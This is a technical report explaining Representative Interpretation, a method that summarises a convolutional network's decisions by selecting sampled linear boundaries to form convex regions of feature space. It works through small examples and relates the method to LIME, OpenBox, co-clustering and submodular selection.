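# Summarising a neural network's decisions with representative examples: co-clustering and submodular selection

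## Decision regions, and what it means to summarise them with examples

A neural network that classifies images takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes the label using millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it labelled one picture a dog and another a cat. Interpretability research tries to explain such decisions. One branch uses examples. Its methods find groups of pictures that the network handles in the same way and show a person a few from each group. *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a method, called Representative Interpretation (RI), and is the central work in this report.

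### From a picture to a class

One of the networks that Lam and colleagues examined tells cats from dogs. It is a VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, which they trained on a public collection of 25,000 photographs. Its early layers slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, high where some visual pattern occurs and low elsewhere, and later layers filter those grids in turn. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of such grids, called the picture's feature map. The layers after it form the head, which turns the whole feature map into one score per class. If dog scores 4.1 and cat scores 1.3, the network predicts dog. In symbols, ψ(x) is the feature map of picture x, G is the head, and the predicted class is the one with the largest entry in G(ψ(x)).

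We can think of a feature map as a point. A map with two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper; a real one has many thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The head assigns a class to every point in this space. All the points it classifies as dog make up the decision region for dogs, and the decision boundary is where the dog and cat scores tie.

RI applies to networks whose hidden units are piecewise linear. The most common such unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in the head switches between these two states, the head is linear and the scores tie along a flat surface, or a straight line on the sheet of paper. Where a unit switches, the surface may bend. The boundary between cats and dogs therefore consists of flat pieces, possibly a huge number of them, and the region behind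 it may have dents or be split into separate parts.

Nobody can draw such a region or list its sides, so Lam and colleagues use a simpler part of it. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional sketch in which a jagged boundary separates dogs from cats. Three pieces of the boundary, extended as straight lines, enclose a triangle within the decision region for dogs. The triangle contains the picture under study, many other dogs and no cats. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex part of this kind, cut out by a few chosen pieces of the boundary, is a selected region, though the 2021 paper also calls it a decision region. The number of pictures inside is its coverage, and those pictures are the examples.

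### Why an explanation of one picture may fail on the next

Most explanation methods start from a single prediction. A heat map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the winning score. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a small linear model instead. For a photograph, LIME splits the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the network's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of patches, ten in the paper's example photograph, to those outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. A patch with a large positive weight is evidence for the class, and one with a negative weight is evidence against it.

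This procedure does not test the weights on any other picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. Two years later, the same three researchers illustrated this problem with their own method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Their example is a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to count towards a positive label there too. Each explanation is accurate close to the sentence it came from, but the reader is not told where it stops applying, a defect that Ribeiro and colleagues call unclear coverage.

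Heat maps have the same problem. Lam and colleagues describe a network that separates food from everything else. They took the weights behind three kinds of heat map for a picture of people outdoors and reused them on the picture's nearest neighbours in feature space. The maps highlighted the human bodies in the original picture but the scenery in its neighbours. This is a single example from researchers proposing a rival method, and the designers of the heat maps had not offered the weights for reuse. Still, someone who has only the first map cannot tell that its explanation does not extend to these similar pictures.

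Nobody has the patience to read a separate explanation for each of thousands of pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues treat that patience as a budget of B explained examples and ask which B the program should show. Their data are good evidence that looking at explanations is worth the trouble. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts from the same source but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give about 50%. A second version, trained after removing many words that do not generalise, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the first classifier, which did worse on the web pages. Explained examples exposed the fault by showing that the first classifier gave weight to words like "Posting",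 which has nothing to do with religion but occurs in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between the two classifiers after seeing explanations for six posts. Most chose correctly, and they did clearly better when an algorithm had picked the posts for variety than when the posts were picked at random. This is evidence that selecting examples helps, but the experiment used text and word weights, so the result may not hold for photographs and regions of feature space.

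### What "unsupervised" means

RI draws its examples from a pool of reference images, and it is unsupervised in the sense that nobody has to annotate them. No person says whether a photograph really shows a dog, and no person marks human concepts such as "ear" or "fur", which some other explanation methods require. (In the experiments the true labels did help to balance the pool, with 2,500 pictures sampled from each class for the cat-and-dog network, but they play no part after that.)

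RI uses the network's own predictions to sort the pool into same-class images, which the network assigns to the same class as the picture under study, and other-class images, which it assigns to a different class. If the network mistakes a terrier for a cat, the terrier counts as a cat. This is correct here because the summary is meant to describe the classifier, including its mistakes, and true labels would hide those mistakes.

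### Grouping rows and columns at once

RI has to find a group of images and, at the same time, a group of boundary pieces that encloses them. Lam and colleagues describe this as co-clustering, which has an older and simpler use in sorting documents. Here are five short documents and how often each of four words occurs in them.

| | pitching | shuttle | players | orbital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
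| Document 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Documents 1 and 3 are both about baseball but share no words, so a word-by-word comparison makes them look as different from each other as either is from document 5. "Pitching" and "players" occur together in document 4, which is a reason to group them. Once they are grouped, documents 1 and 3 look the same, with three baseball words each. The rows now fall into {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5}, the columns into baseball words and space words, and the table shrinks to four numbers, 10 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 7 in the second. Grouping the columns improved the grouping of the rows, and grouping the rows also helps to group the columns.

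Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, represented a document collection as a graph linking documents to words, and cut the graph into parts that each contain both. Dhillon, Mallela and Modha (2003), in *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering*, measured the quality of a grouping by mutual information, which is how much knowing the row reduces uncertainty about the column, in bits. Merging rows or columns never increases mutual information, and the best co-clustering into a given number of groups loses the least. In their example, merging a table of six rows and six columns into three row groups and two column groups reduces the mutual information from about 0.70 bits to 0.60.

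Their algorithm holds the word groups fixed and moves each document to the group with the nearest profile, then holds the document groups fixed and does the same for the words. It repeats these steps until the loss hardly falls any more. On 500 posts from two political newsgroups, the resulting document groups matched the true newsgroups for 98% of posts, against 64% when the program grouped only the documents. On five newsgroups the figures were 87% and 34%. The comparison slightly favours co-clustering, because Dhillon and colleagues report its best result over several numbers of word groups, and identifying the best result requires the true labels. But this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

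RI uses a table with images as rows and pieces of the boundary as columns. It searches for one group of images and one group of boundary pieces and doesn't group the rest, so it uses the idea of co-clustering but not this algorithm.

### Diminishing returns, greedy choice and hard problems

The problem of choosing a few items that together cover a lot has a known mathematical structure. Suppose there are eight images, numbered 1 to 8, and three candidate examples that can each represent some of the images.

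| Candidate | Images it covers | New images if chosen first | New images if chosen after M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | – |
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |

What a candidate adds depends on what is already there. M adds five images to an empty selection, two to a selection that contains P, and none to one that contains both P and Q. It never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one inside it. A function of sets with this property is submodular. Formally, f is submodular if, whenever S is a subset of T and e is an item outside T,

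f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T).

Here f(S) is the number of images that the candidates in S cover between them.

Now suppose there is room for two candidates. At each step, a greedy algorithm adds the item that looks best, and it never removes an item it has added. It starts with M, which covers five images, then adds Q, which covers two more, for a total of seven. P and Q together would have covered all eight, but choosing M first ruled out that pair.

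Greedy selection can miss the best choice, but when the task is to pick a fixed number of items that cover as much as possible, it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee depends on submodularity and on that particular task. In RI, the task is instead to keep one quantity low while pushing another past a threshold, so the guarantee does not apply.

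With three candidates one can try every pair, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as candidates are added. Lam and colleagues work with 50 sampled pieces of boundary, which have 2^50 subsets. Checking them all for a single picture, at a million subsets a second, would take about 36 years. A cleverer search might skip most of them, but there is reason to doubt that any search is fast in every case, because the coverage problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many for which people have sought one for decades without success. Co-clustering in Dhillon's sense and the class of problems to which RI belongs are also NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular small instance may still be easy, but it explains why researchers in this field settle for greedy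 or step-by-step improvement.

### Choosing boundaries or choosing images

A method of this kind can select images directly, as the 2016 LIME paper does with documents. Each document covers the words that matter in its explanation, and words that matter in many documents get more weight. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly picks the document that adds the most uncovered weight. In a toy table of five documents and five words, the second document covers two words, the third adds nothing new, and the fifth adds two more, so the algorithm picks the second and fifth and leaves one low-weight word uncovered.

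A method can also select pieces of boundary, as RI does, and take every image inside the region they enclose as an example. Adding a boundary can only shrink that region, whereas adding an example can only enlarge what a set of examples covers. The quantity with diminishing returns is then the number of images the boundaries exclude.

A region also provides a way to test whether a new photograph belongs to it. One computes the photograph's feature map and checks which side of each boundary it falls on. A set of example images provides no such test unless someone adds a measure of closeness. Lam and colleagues also object that methods which choose prototypes, real examples meant to stand for many others, take very little account of how the model decides. This objection is fair for methods that compare only the images themselves, but not for the selection method in the LIME paper, which ranks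 documents using explanations of the model's predictions. Whether a summary uses boundaries or images therefore does not by itself determine how faithful it is to the network.

The next four sections cover RI from sampling boundary pieces to producing heat maps, with small worked examples and the published measurements. A fifth applies the same selection method to graph networks. Later sections discuss how well a few convex regions fit current architectures and compare RI with prototypes, discovered concepts and rules.

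## Sampling pieces of the decision boundary

RI first collects pieces of the decision boundary and then selects among them. To collect them, it uses a property of piecewise linear networks that Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used in an earlier method, OpenBox, described in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Three of those researchers later worked on RI.

### One linear classifier per activation region

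Take a head so small that we can follow it by hand. Its feature map has two numbers, t1 and t2, and it has two ReLU units. The cat score is always 0, and the dog score is

s = 1 + ReLU(t1) − 2·ReLU(t2 − 2).

The head predicts dog where s is positive and cat where s is negative. The first unit is on when t1 is above 0, and the second is on when t2 is above 2. If both are on, ReLU(t1) is t1 and ReLU(t2 − 2) is t2 − 2, so s = t1 − 2·t2 + 5. If only the first is on, the last term is 0 and s = 1 + t1. Each of the four combinations of on and off gives a linear formula for s.

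In a larger head, matrices do the same job. Suppose there are two hidden layers, with weights M₁, M₂ and M₃ and biases c₁, c₂ and c₃. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The class scores at feature map t are then

M₃D₂(M₂D₁(M₁t + c₁) + c₂) + c₃.

As long as no unit switches, D₁ and D₂ are constant, so we can multiply the layers out into a single weight matrix, M₃D₂M₂D₁M₁, and a single bias, M₃D₂M₂D₁c₁ + M₃D₂c₂ + c₃.

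All the points with the same combination of on and off units form an activation region, which Chu and colleagues prove is convex. A unit in the first layer is on or off depending on which side of a flat surface t lies, so fixing its state restricts t to one side. Once the states of the first layer are fixed, the inputs to the second layer are also linear in t, so the same argument applies to its units. Together, these restrictions leave a convex region with flat sides. The network is therefore exactly equal to a set of linear classifiers, one per activation region. OpenBox applies this to the whole network, starting from the pixels, while RI applies it only to the head.

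OpenBox passes each training example through the network, records which ReLU units are on, and stores a new linear classifier whenever that combination is new. It does not list every possible combination, since N units can have up to 2^N.

### What the OpenBox experiments found

The networks in the 2018 experiments were tiny even for their time. One had 22 hidden units and learned to separate 20,000 points in the plane into two classes. The training points fell into 266 activation regions, out of about 4.2 million possible combinations of active and inactive units. Two others had ten hidden units each and classified small greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The training images fell into 78 of the 1,024 possible combinations for the network that told ankle boots from bags, and 23 for the one that told coats from pullovers. These counts include only regions that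 contain a training example, so each network may have more.

Chu and colleagues then compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each pair of classes. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's predictions differed, especially for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. They also compared the explanation of each image with that of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave both images identical weights in about half of the cases, because they lay in the same region. LIME's explanations were less alike throughout. Finally, they set the pixels with the largest weights to zero. The network's predictions changed more when OpenBox had supplied the weights. This is better evidence than the first test that exact weights are useful, because the algebra did not guarantee the result.

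The exact weights for coats and pullovers looked too cluttered to read until Chu and colleagues retrained the network to use few weights and no negative ones. Retraining left test accuracy almost unchanged (86.7% against 86.8%). In the retrained network, a single activation region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so one linear classifier explained the network's decisions on nearly all of them.

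That is unlikely in a large network, where similar pictures can easily differ in the state of at least one unit. Lam and colleagues object that an OpenBox explanation applies only to a very small neighbourhood. RI uses the same algebra but builds regions that can span many activation regions.

### One reference image, one linear boundary

Let ΔG(t) be the gap between the two highest class scores at feature map t. For a sampled reference image with feature map t, Lam and colleagues compute

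W = the gradient of ΔG at t, and b = ΔG(t) − ⟨W, t⟩,

where ⟨W, t⟩ multiplies matching entries of W and t and adds up the products. The linear boundary consists of all points u with ⟨W, u⟩ + b = 0.

This is a shorter form of OpenBox. Each score is linear inside an activation region, so the gradient of the gap is the leading class's row of the multiplied-out weight matrix minus the runner-up's row, and b is the difference between their biases. Standard software computes the gradient in one backward pass, without forming the multiplied-out matrix. The linear boundary is where the two leading scores would tie if the formula that holds at t held everywhere.

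RI samples 50 reference images and gets one linear boundary from each. Two images in the same activation region with the same two leading classes give the same boundary. In the retrained coat-and-pullover network, about 49 of 50 randomly chosen training images would fall in the largest region, so the sample would contain very few distinct boundaries. A large head, by contrast, has far too many boundaries to collect. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the number of activation regions grows exponentially with the input dimension and that computing all of them is intractable for most networks. The standard VGG-19 head has 8,192 ReLU units, which allow at most 2^8192 combinations, a number with 2,467 digits. Lam and colleagues chose 50 reference images because larger samples hardly changed their results.

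### A real piece and a spurious one

Lam and colleagues write that the surface this rule produces "is exactly a linear boundary" of the network, meaning one of the flat pieces that make up its decision boundary. In the small head, this is true of only some of the sampled surfaces.

At the point (1, 2.5), both units are on and s = 1. The gradient is W = (1, −2), and b = 1 − (1 − 5) = 5, so the linear boundary is t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0. The point (1, 3) lies on this boundary, and s = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 there. Raising t2 slightly from 3 changes the prediction to cat, and lowering it slightly gives dog, so this part of the surface is a real decision boundary.

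If we start from (1, 1) instead, only the first unit is on and s = 2. The gradient is (1, 0), b = 2 − 1 = 1, and the linear boundary is t1 = −1. The point (−1, 1) lies on this line, but s = 1 there and the head also predicts dog for every nearby point on either side, so (−1, 1) isn't on the decision boundary.

The rule fails here because it uses the formula s = 1 + t1 outside the region where it is valid. For s to reach zero while the second unit is off, ReLU(t1) would have to equal −1, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) covers the general case for one hidden layer. The scores tie on a flat surface in the space of the units' outputs, but no input corresponds to any part of that surface where an output would have to be negative.

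Applying the rule once in each of the four activation regions gives the following.

| Units on | Sampled point | Dog score in that region | Linear boundary | Contains a piece of the decision boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 2.5) | t1 − 2·t2 + 5 | t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0 | Yes, where t1 > 0 |
| Second only | (−1, 2.2) | 5 − 2·t2 | t2 = 2.5 | Yes, where t1 < 0 |
| First only | (1, 1) | 1 + t1 | t1 = −1 | No |
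| Neither | (−1, 1) | 1 | None, because W = 0 | – |

Even a linear boundary that coincides with the decision boundary does so only along part of its length. The first one in the table continues to the left of t1 = 0 and passes through (−3, 1), where s = 1 and the head predicts dog on both sides. A method that extends flat pieces to cut out a convex region cannot avoid some overreach of this kind. The surface t1 = −1 differs because no part of it coincides with the decision boundary.

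### When a sampled surface is real

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proves that the whole decision boundary of a two-class network can be formed by taking the linear boundary for each activation region, keeping only the part inside that region, and joining the parts together. A linear boundary therefore contains real decision boundary from its own activation region exactly when it passes through that region.

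The 2018 paper already contained evidence against the later claim. In the plot of their network for points in the plane, Chu and colleagues distinguished activation regions that the decision boundary crosses from those it does not. They noted that the uncrossed regions hold points of a single class. An image sampled from an uncrossed region yields a surface like t1 = −1, or no surface.

With three or more classes, the two classes that score highest at an input may tie at a point where a third scores higher. Suppose that in one activation region the dog score is 4, the cat score is t and the fox score is 3t − 4. At t = 1, dog leads and cat is second, so the rule sets the dog and cat scores equal, which gives t = 4. The fox score there is 8, and the network predicts fox. A general condition can be derived from how Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks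 via Maximization of Linear Regions*, divide each activation region among the classes. The surface where two classes tie must pass through its activation region, and at some point on the surface inside that region, the tied classes must score at least as high as all the others. Of the four networks that Lam and colleagues examined, this matters for the one that sorts retinal scans into four classes.

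Croce and colleagues also provide a quick way to recognise many real surfaces. They compare the distance from a point to the nearest side of its activation region with the distance to the nearest surface where its class would tie with another. If the surface is at least as close, its nearest point lies inside the region and is the nearest point of the decision boundary. From (1, 2.5) the nearest side is 0.5 away and the surface is 1/√5, or about 0.45, away, so the surface is real. From (1, 1) the nearest side is 1 away and the surface is 2 away. This does not prove the surface spurious, because it might still cross the region somewhere else. A linear programme, which standard solvers handle well, can check whether any point satisfies both the equation of the surface and all the inequalities that define the region. Here no point does, because t1 cannot be both −1 and above 0.

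Lam and colleagues do not report checking how many of RI's surfaces are real. Croce and colleagues found that activation regions in normally trained networks are so small that the distance to their sides gives no useful guarantee, which suggests that many sampled images would fail the quick test. However, a surface that fails the quick test may still be real, and Croce and colleagues' illustrations use small networks and regions in pixel space, so the proportion of real surfaces in a VGG-19 head could be high or low.

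### What the samples say about the network's decisions

Lam and colleagues call the selected linear boundaries the network's "decision logic". This is too strong for a spurious surface, since the network does not change its prediction there. The surface's W is still the true gradient at the sampled image, so it correctly shows which features raise or lower the top class's lead at that image. But the image under study usually lies in another activation region, where the head may weight the features differently.

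A spurious surface may also look useful. Suppose the reference images include dogs at (1, 1) and cats at (−2, 3). The surface t1 = −1 separates them perfectly, so a selection procedure could choose it. But a new picture at (0, 3) would fall on the dogs' side although the head classifies it as a cat, and a dog at (−2, 1) would fall on the cats' side. The real surface, t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0, puts the picture at (0, 3) on the cats' side. In RI, the claim that a selected region contains one class therefore rests on checking the reference images inside it, and the sampling rule adds no guarantee. The right way to measure how well the region matches the network is to test it on new images, and it could do well on them even if some of its surfaces were spurious.

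### Computing the boundary exactly

RI samples pieces of the decision boundary because the exact boundary is hard to compute. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that for ReLU networks, each piece of the boundary is linear, and the difficulty comes from the number of relevant regions and the way their pieces fit together.

SplineCam, the method of Humayun and colleagues, reduces the work by analysing only a two-dimensional slice of pixel space, such as the plane through three images. It starts with a polygon in that plane and cuts it along the lines where first-layer units switch. It then cuts the resulting polygons along the lines where second-layer units switch, and so on through the layers. In each final polygon the network is linear, so the boundary there is a straight segment that SplineCam can compute exactly, up to rounding. For a network with one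 hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 8,000 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

Every point on these segments lies on the decision boundary, and Humayun and colleagues turned some of these points back into pictures. In a network that reads handwritten digits, some of the pictures on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly threes, which suggests the boundary is in the wrong place. But a slice shows only two dimensions out of thousands, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

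Another approach follows the boundary from region to region. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) applies it to networks whose zero surface is used to prove that a controlled system stays safe. The algorithm starts in an activation region that the surface crosses, finds the sides of the region that the surface crosses, and moves through them to the neighbouring regions. If the surface is connected, this search finds every region the surface crosses and skips the others, which produce spurious surfaces. A classifier's boundary may have several separate parts, and the search would then need a starting point on each.

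The number of neighbours is a serious obstacle in a head as large as VGG-19's, because an algorithm would have to check thousands of sides to leave the first region. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost any choice of weights, each region has at least as many neighbours as there are inputs or units in the first hidden layer, whichever is smaller. The standard VGG-19 head has 25,088 inputs after pooling and two hidden layers of 4,096 units each. Each activation region therefore has at least 4,096 neighbours, and at most 8,192 because crossing a side switches exactly one unit.

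One can also enclose the boundary without locating it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) computes regions in which every point provably receives the same class. If both classes have such regions, the whole boundary must lie in the gap between them. The gap was narrow in a toy example with three inputs.

### Searching for points on the boundary

For large networks, searching for individual boundary points is easier. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for two ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, on 100 correctly classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each photograph, an optimiser looked for the smallest change that alters the prediction, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They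 also picked random directions between these and located the boundary along each by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval in which the prediction changes. This search needs only the network's outputs, so it also works with smooth activation functions, for which RI's algebra isn't exact.

Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary grew only slowly as they added directions, so the boundary is close to a photograph in many independent directions. A single linear boundary per image can describe very little of this. Real boundary points may also mean little to a person. In the normally trained network, the changes became visible only beyond about the 50th direction, so the nearest pieces of boundary separate a photograph from copies that look the same. These measurements were made in pixel space, and the boundary in feature space may behave differently.

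Binary search might also be a simple way to keep RI from sampling spurious surfaces. The search would run along the straight line between the feature maps of a same-class and an other-class image to find a point where the prediction changes, and RI would apply its sampling rule just before that point. In the small head, the dog at (1, 1) gave the spurious surface t1 = −1. Between it and a cat at (1, 4), the prediction changes at (1, 3), and applying the rule just before that point gives the real surface t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0. Twenty halvings narrow the interval about a millionfold, and each takes one pass through the head, so finding 50 such surfaces would take little compute. Points on the line may not be the feature map of any actual picture, and Lam and colleagues did not test this variant, so whether it would improve RI's explanations is unknown.

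## Choosing images and boundaries together as a co-clustering problem

Each linear boundary divides feature space into two halves, and RI keeps the half that contains x, the image under study. If RI selects several boundaries, the selected region is the overlap of these halves and is always convex. Lam and colleagues look for the selection whose region contains as many reference images as possible and no images from other classes.

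In symbols, let R be the set of reference images, D(x) the other-class images among them, and 𝒫 the set of all linear boundaries of the head. For a selection P, write P ∩ R for the reference images inside its region and |P ∩ R| for their number. The problem is to

maximise |P ∩ R| over all P ⊆ 𝒫, subject to |P ∩ D(x)| = 0.

Without the condition, the best selection would contain no boundaries, because adding a boundary can only shrink the region. The region would then be the whole feature space and cover every reference image. For the cat-and-dog network, that would be 5,000 correctly classified images, exactly half of them cats. The maximisation is also needed, because selecting every boundary would meet the condition but might leave a region containing only x.

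Selecting every boundary always meets the condition. The predicted class changes somewhere along the straight line in feature space from x to any other-class image, and there the line passes through a flat piece of the decision boundary. A straight line crosses a flat surface only once, so x and the other image lie on opposite sides of that surface, however far it extends. (This ignores coincidences, such as a line that runs along the surface.) So for every other-class image, 𝒫 contains a boundary that excludes it.

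Taking the boundaries from the network also matters. The standard VGG-19 head has 25,088 inputs, and the largest reference pool in the 2021 experiments had 10,000 images. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat surface can separate them into any two groups, barring exact coincidences in their positions. If RI could use any flat surface, one would be enough to separate the same-class images from all the others, but that surface might have little to do with how the head computes its scores.

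### The problem as a table

We can write the problem as a table with one row per reference image and one column per boundary. An entry is 1 if the image lies on the same side of the boundary as x, and 0 otherwise. We fill in each entry by computing ⟨W, t⟩ + b for the feature maps of the image and x and comparing the signs.

Suppose x is a dog at (1, 2.5) and the boundary is t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0, from the small head in the previous section. The left side equals 1 for x and −1 for a cat at (0, 3), so the cat's entry is 0. It also equals −1 for a picture at (−2, 2), so that entry is 0 too, although the head classifies the picture as a dog. A 0 therefore does not mean that the network assigns a different class.

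Here is a table for six reference images and four boundaries, where x is again a dog.

| Image | Network's class | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Selecting a set of columns keeps only the rows that have a 1 in every selected column. Selecting h1 alone keeps images 1, 2, 3 and 6, which breaks the condition because 6 is a cat. We need h1 or h3 to exclude cat 5, and h2 or h4 to exclude cat 6, so there are four pairs to compare.

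| Selection | Dogs inside | Cats inside |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| h1 and h4 | 1, 3 | none |
| h2 and h3 | 1, 2 | none |
| h3 and h4 | 1, 4 | none |

Adding a third boundary to any of these pairs cannot add another dog, so h1 and h2 are the best selection, with three dogs. Selecting all four boundaries would leave only image 1.

Each boundary excludes one dog and one cat, so they look equally good individually. Together, h1 and h2 exclude both cats but only one dog, because they exclude the same dog and different cats. RI therefore has to evaluate boundaries in combination.

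### How far the name "co-clustering" fits

In the example, RI finds two groups together: images 1, 2 and 3, and boundaries h1 and h2. They form a block of six 1s in the table.

Lam and colleagues cite the 2003 paper by Dhillon and colleagues for the term "co-clustering". That paper defines a co-clustering as a pair of maps, one assigning each row to exactly one row group and the other assigning each column to exactly one column group. The aim is to lose as little mutual information as possible. Dhillon and colleagues prove that this loss equals the relative entropy, a standard measure of distance, between the table and a simplified copy. Each entry of the copy is the total of its block, multiplied by the row's share of its row group and the column's share of its column group.

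We can apply that objective to the six-image table by treating its entries as counts. There are 217 ways to divide the six rows and the four columns into two groups each. The best preserve about 0.16 of the table's 0.53 bits of mutual information. One of these groups dog 3 with cat 5, because both have a 0 under h3, and separates h3 from the other boundaries. Another groups dog 2 with cat 6 and separates h4. Neither recovers the group of images 1, 2 and 3.

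The answers differ because RI's condition depends on the network's classes and Dhillon and colleagues' objective does not. RI also has less freedom than a pair of maps allows. Its choice of columns determines which rows remain, so it searches only over boundaries.

This problem may be better called biclustering. Battaglia, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), in *Co-clustering*, use "co-clustering" for dividing up all the rows and all the columns, and "biclustering" for finding one or more blocks whose entries follow a common pattern, though they note that authors disagree about these names. Castanho, Aidos and Madeira (2024), in *Biclustering data analysis*, treat the two words as synonyms and list a single block as the simplest structure a solution can have. In their terms, RI looks for a constant block, in which every entry has the same value.

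*Scalable biclustering* also notes that biclustering is closely linked to frequent itemset mining, the search for sets of products that many shoppers buy together. If boundaries are the products and images are the shoppers, RI looks for a set of products bought in full by as many shoppers as possible, but by none of the wrong kind.

Running RI on many pictures does not produce a standard co-clustering either. Lam and colleagues ran it on 20 pictures for each two-class network and on 40 for the retinal network. The resulting regions can overlap, and some images may lie in none of them, which some co-clustering methods allow. *Non-Exhaustive, Overlapping Co-Clustering* (2020) argues that real groups often overlap and that some rows belong to no group. But RI's table also changes with x, because a column's 0s and 1s swap when x lies on the other side of that column's boundary. Putting all the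 regions into one table would require two columns per boundary, one for each side.

The table may also determine the group of images but not the group of boundaries. Suppose the sample contains a fifth boundary, h5, that excludes the same images as h2. Then h1 with h2, h1 with h5, and all three together cover the same three dogs. The objective counts only images, so these selections score equally. But they may give different accounts of which features matter, and so of the "decision logic" that is supposed to explain the examples.

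### Allowing for boundaries that the sample misses

RI can select only from a sample of the boundaries, which Lam and colleagues call Q and which contains 50 boundaries in the experiments. If no boundary in Q separates x from some image of another class, that image will lie inside every region RI can build, and no selection will meet the condition. In the table, if Q contained only h1 and h3, cat 6 would have a 1 in both columns and no selection could exclude it.

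Lam and colleagues therefore relax the condition. RI now has to

maximise |P ∩ R| over all P ⊆ Q, subject to |P ∩ D(x)| ≤ δ,

where the tolerance δ is the number of other-class images that may remain inside. They set it to τ(x), the number of other-class images that lie on the same side as x of every sampled boundary. In the table, τ(x) is the number of other-class rows with no 0. Finding it takes one pass through the table, which has 250,000 entries for 5,000 images and 50 boundaries.

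The tolerance δ = τ(x) is the smallest that some selection can meet. The τ(x) other-class images lie inside the region whatever RI selects, so RI must exclude every other-class image that the sample allows it to exclude.

If δ were larger than τ(x), a selection could score higher just by covering more other-class images, because |P ∩ R| counts them too. With all four boundaries in the table, τ(x) is 0 and the best selection covers three dogs. With δ = 1, the best selections are the four single boundaries, each of which covers three dogs and one cat. The region for h1 alone, for example, holds the same three dogs plus cat 6, so the total rises to four without adding a dog. Setting δ = τ(x) prevents this, because every permitted selection contains the same τ(x) other-class images. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which poses the problem for whole classes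 of graphs, avoids the difficulty for any δ by counting only class members in its objective.

### A poor sample can meet the condition

Because the tolerance depends on the sample, a worse sample can lead to a looser condition. The six images show this.

| Boundaries in the sample | τ(x) | Best selection | Dogs inside | Cats inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0 | h1 and h2 | 3 | 0 |
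| h3, h4 | 0 | h3 and h4 | 2 | 0 |
| h1, h3 | 1 | h1 alone, or h3 alone | 3 | 1 |
| One boundary with all six images on x's side | 2 | none needed | 4 | 2 |

All four samples meet their own condition. With h3 and h4, the region is pure but smaller. In the last two rows, coverage rises to four and then six images, but only because the region still contains cats. The last sample again gives the empty selection, which the condition was meant to rule out. In the cat-and-dog pool, the same failure would give τ(x) = 2,500 and a "region" of 5,000 images, half of them cats. High coverage therefore does not show that a summary is good unless we also know how many of the covered images belong to another class.

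The number of boundaries sampled matters a great deal. Suppose each boundary has a 30% chance of separating any given cat from x, independently of the others. One boundary would then leave about 1,750 of 2,500 cats on x's side, five would leave about 420, ten about 70, and thirty almost certainly none. Real boundaries are not independent, because pieces from similar images may all fail to separate the same cats from x, so the true number would probably fall more slowly.

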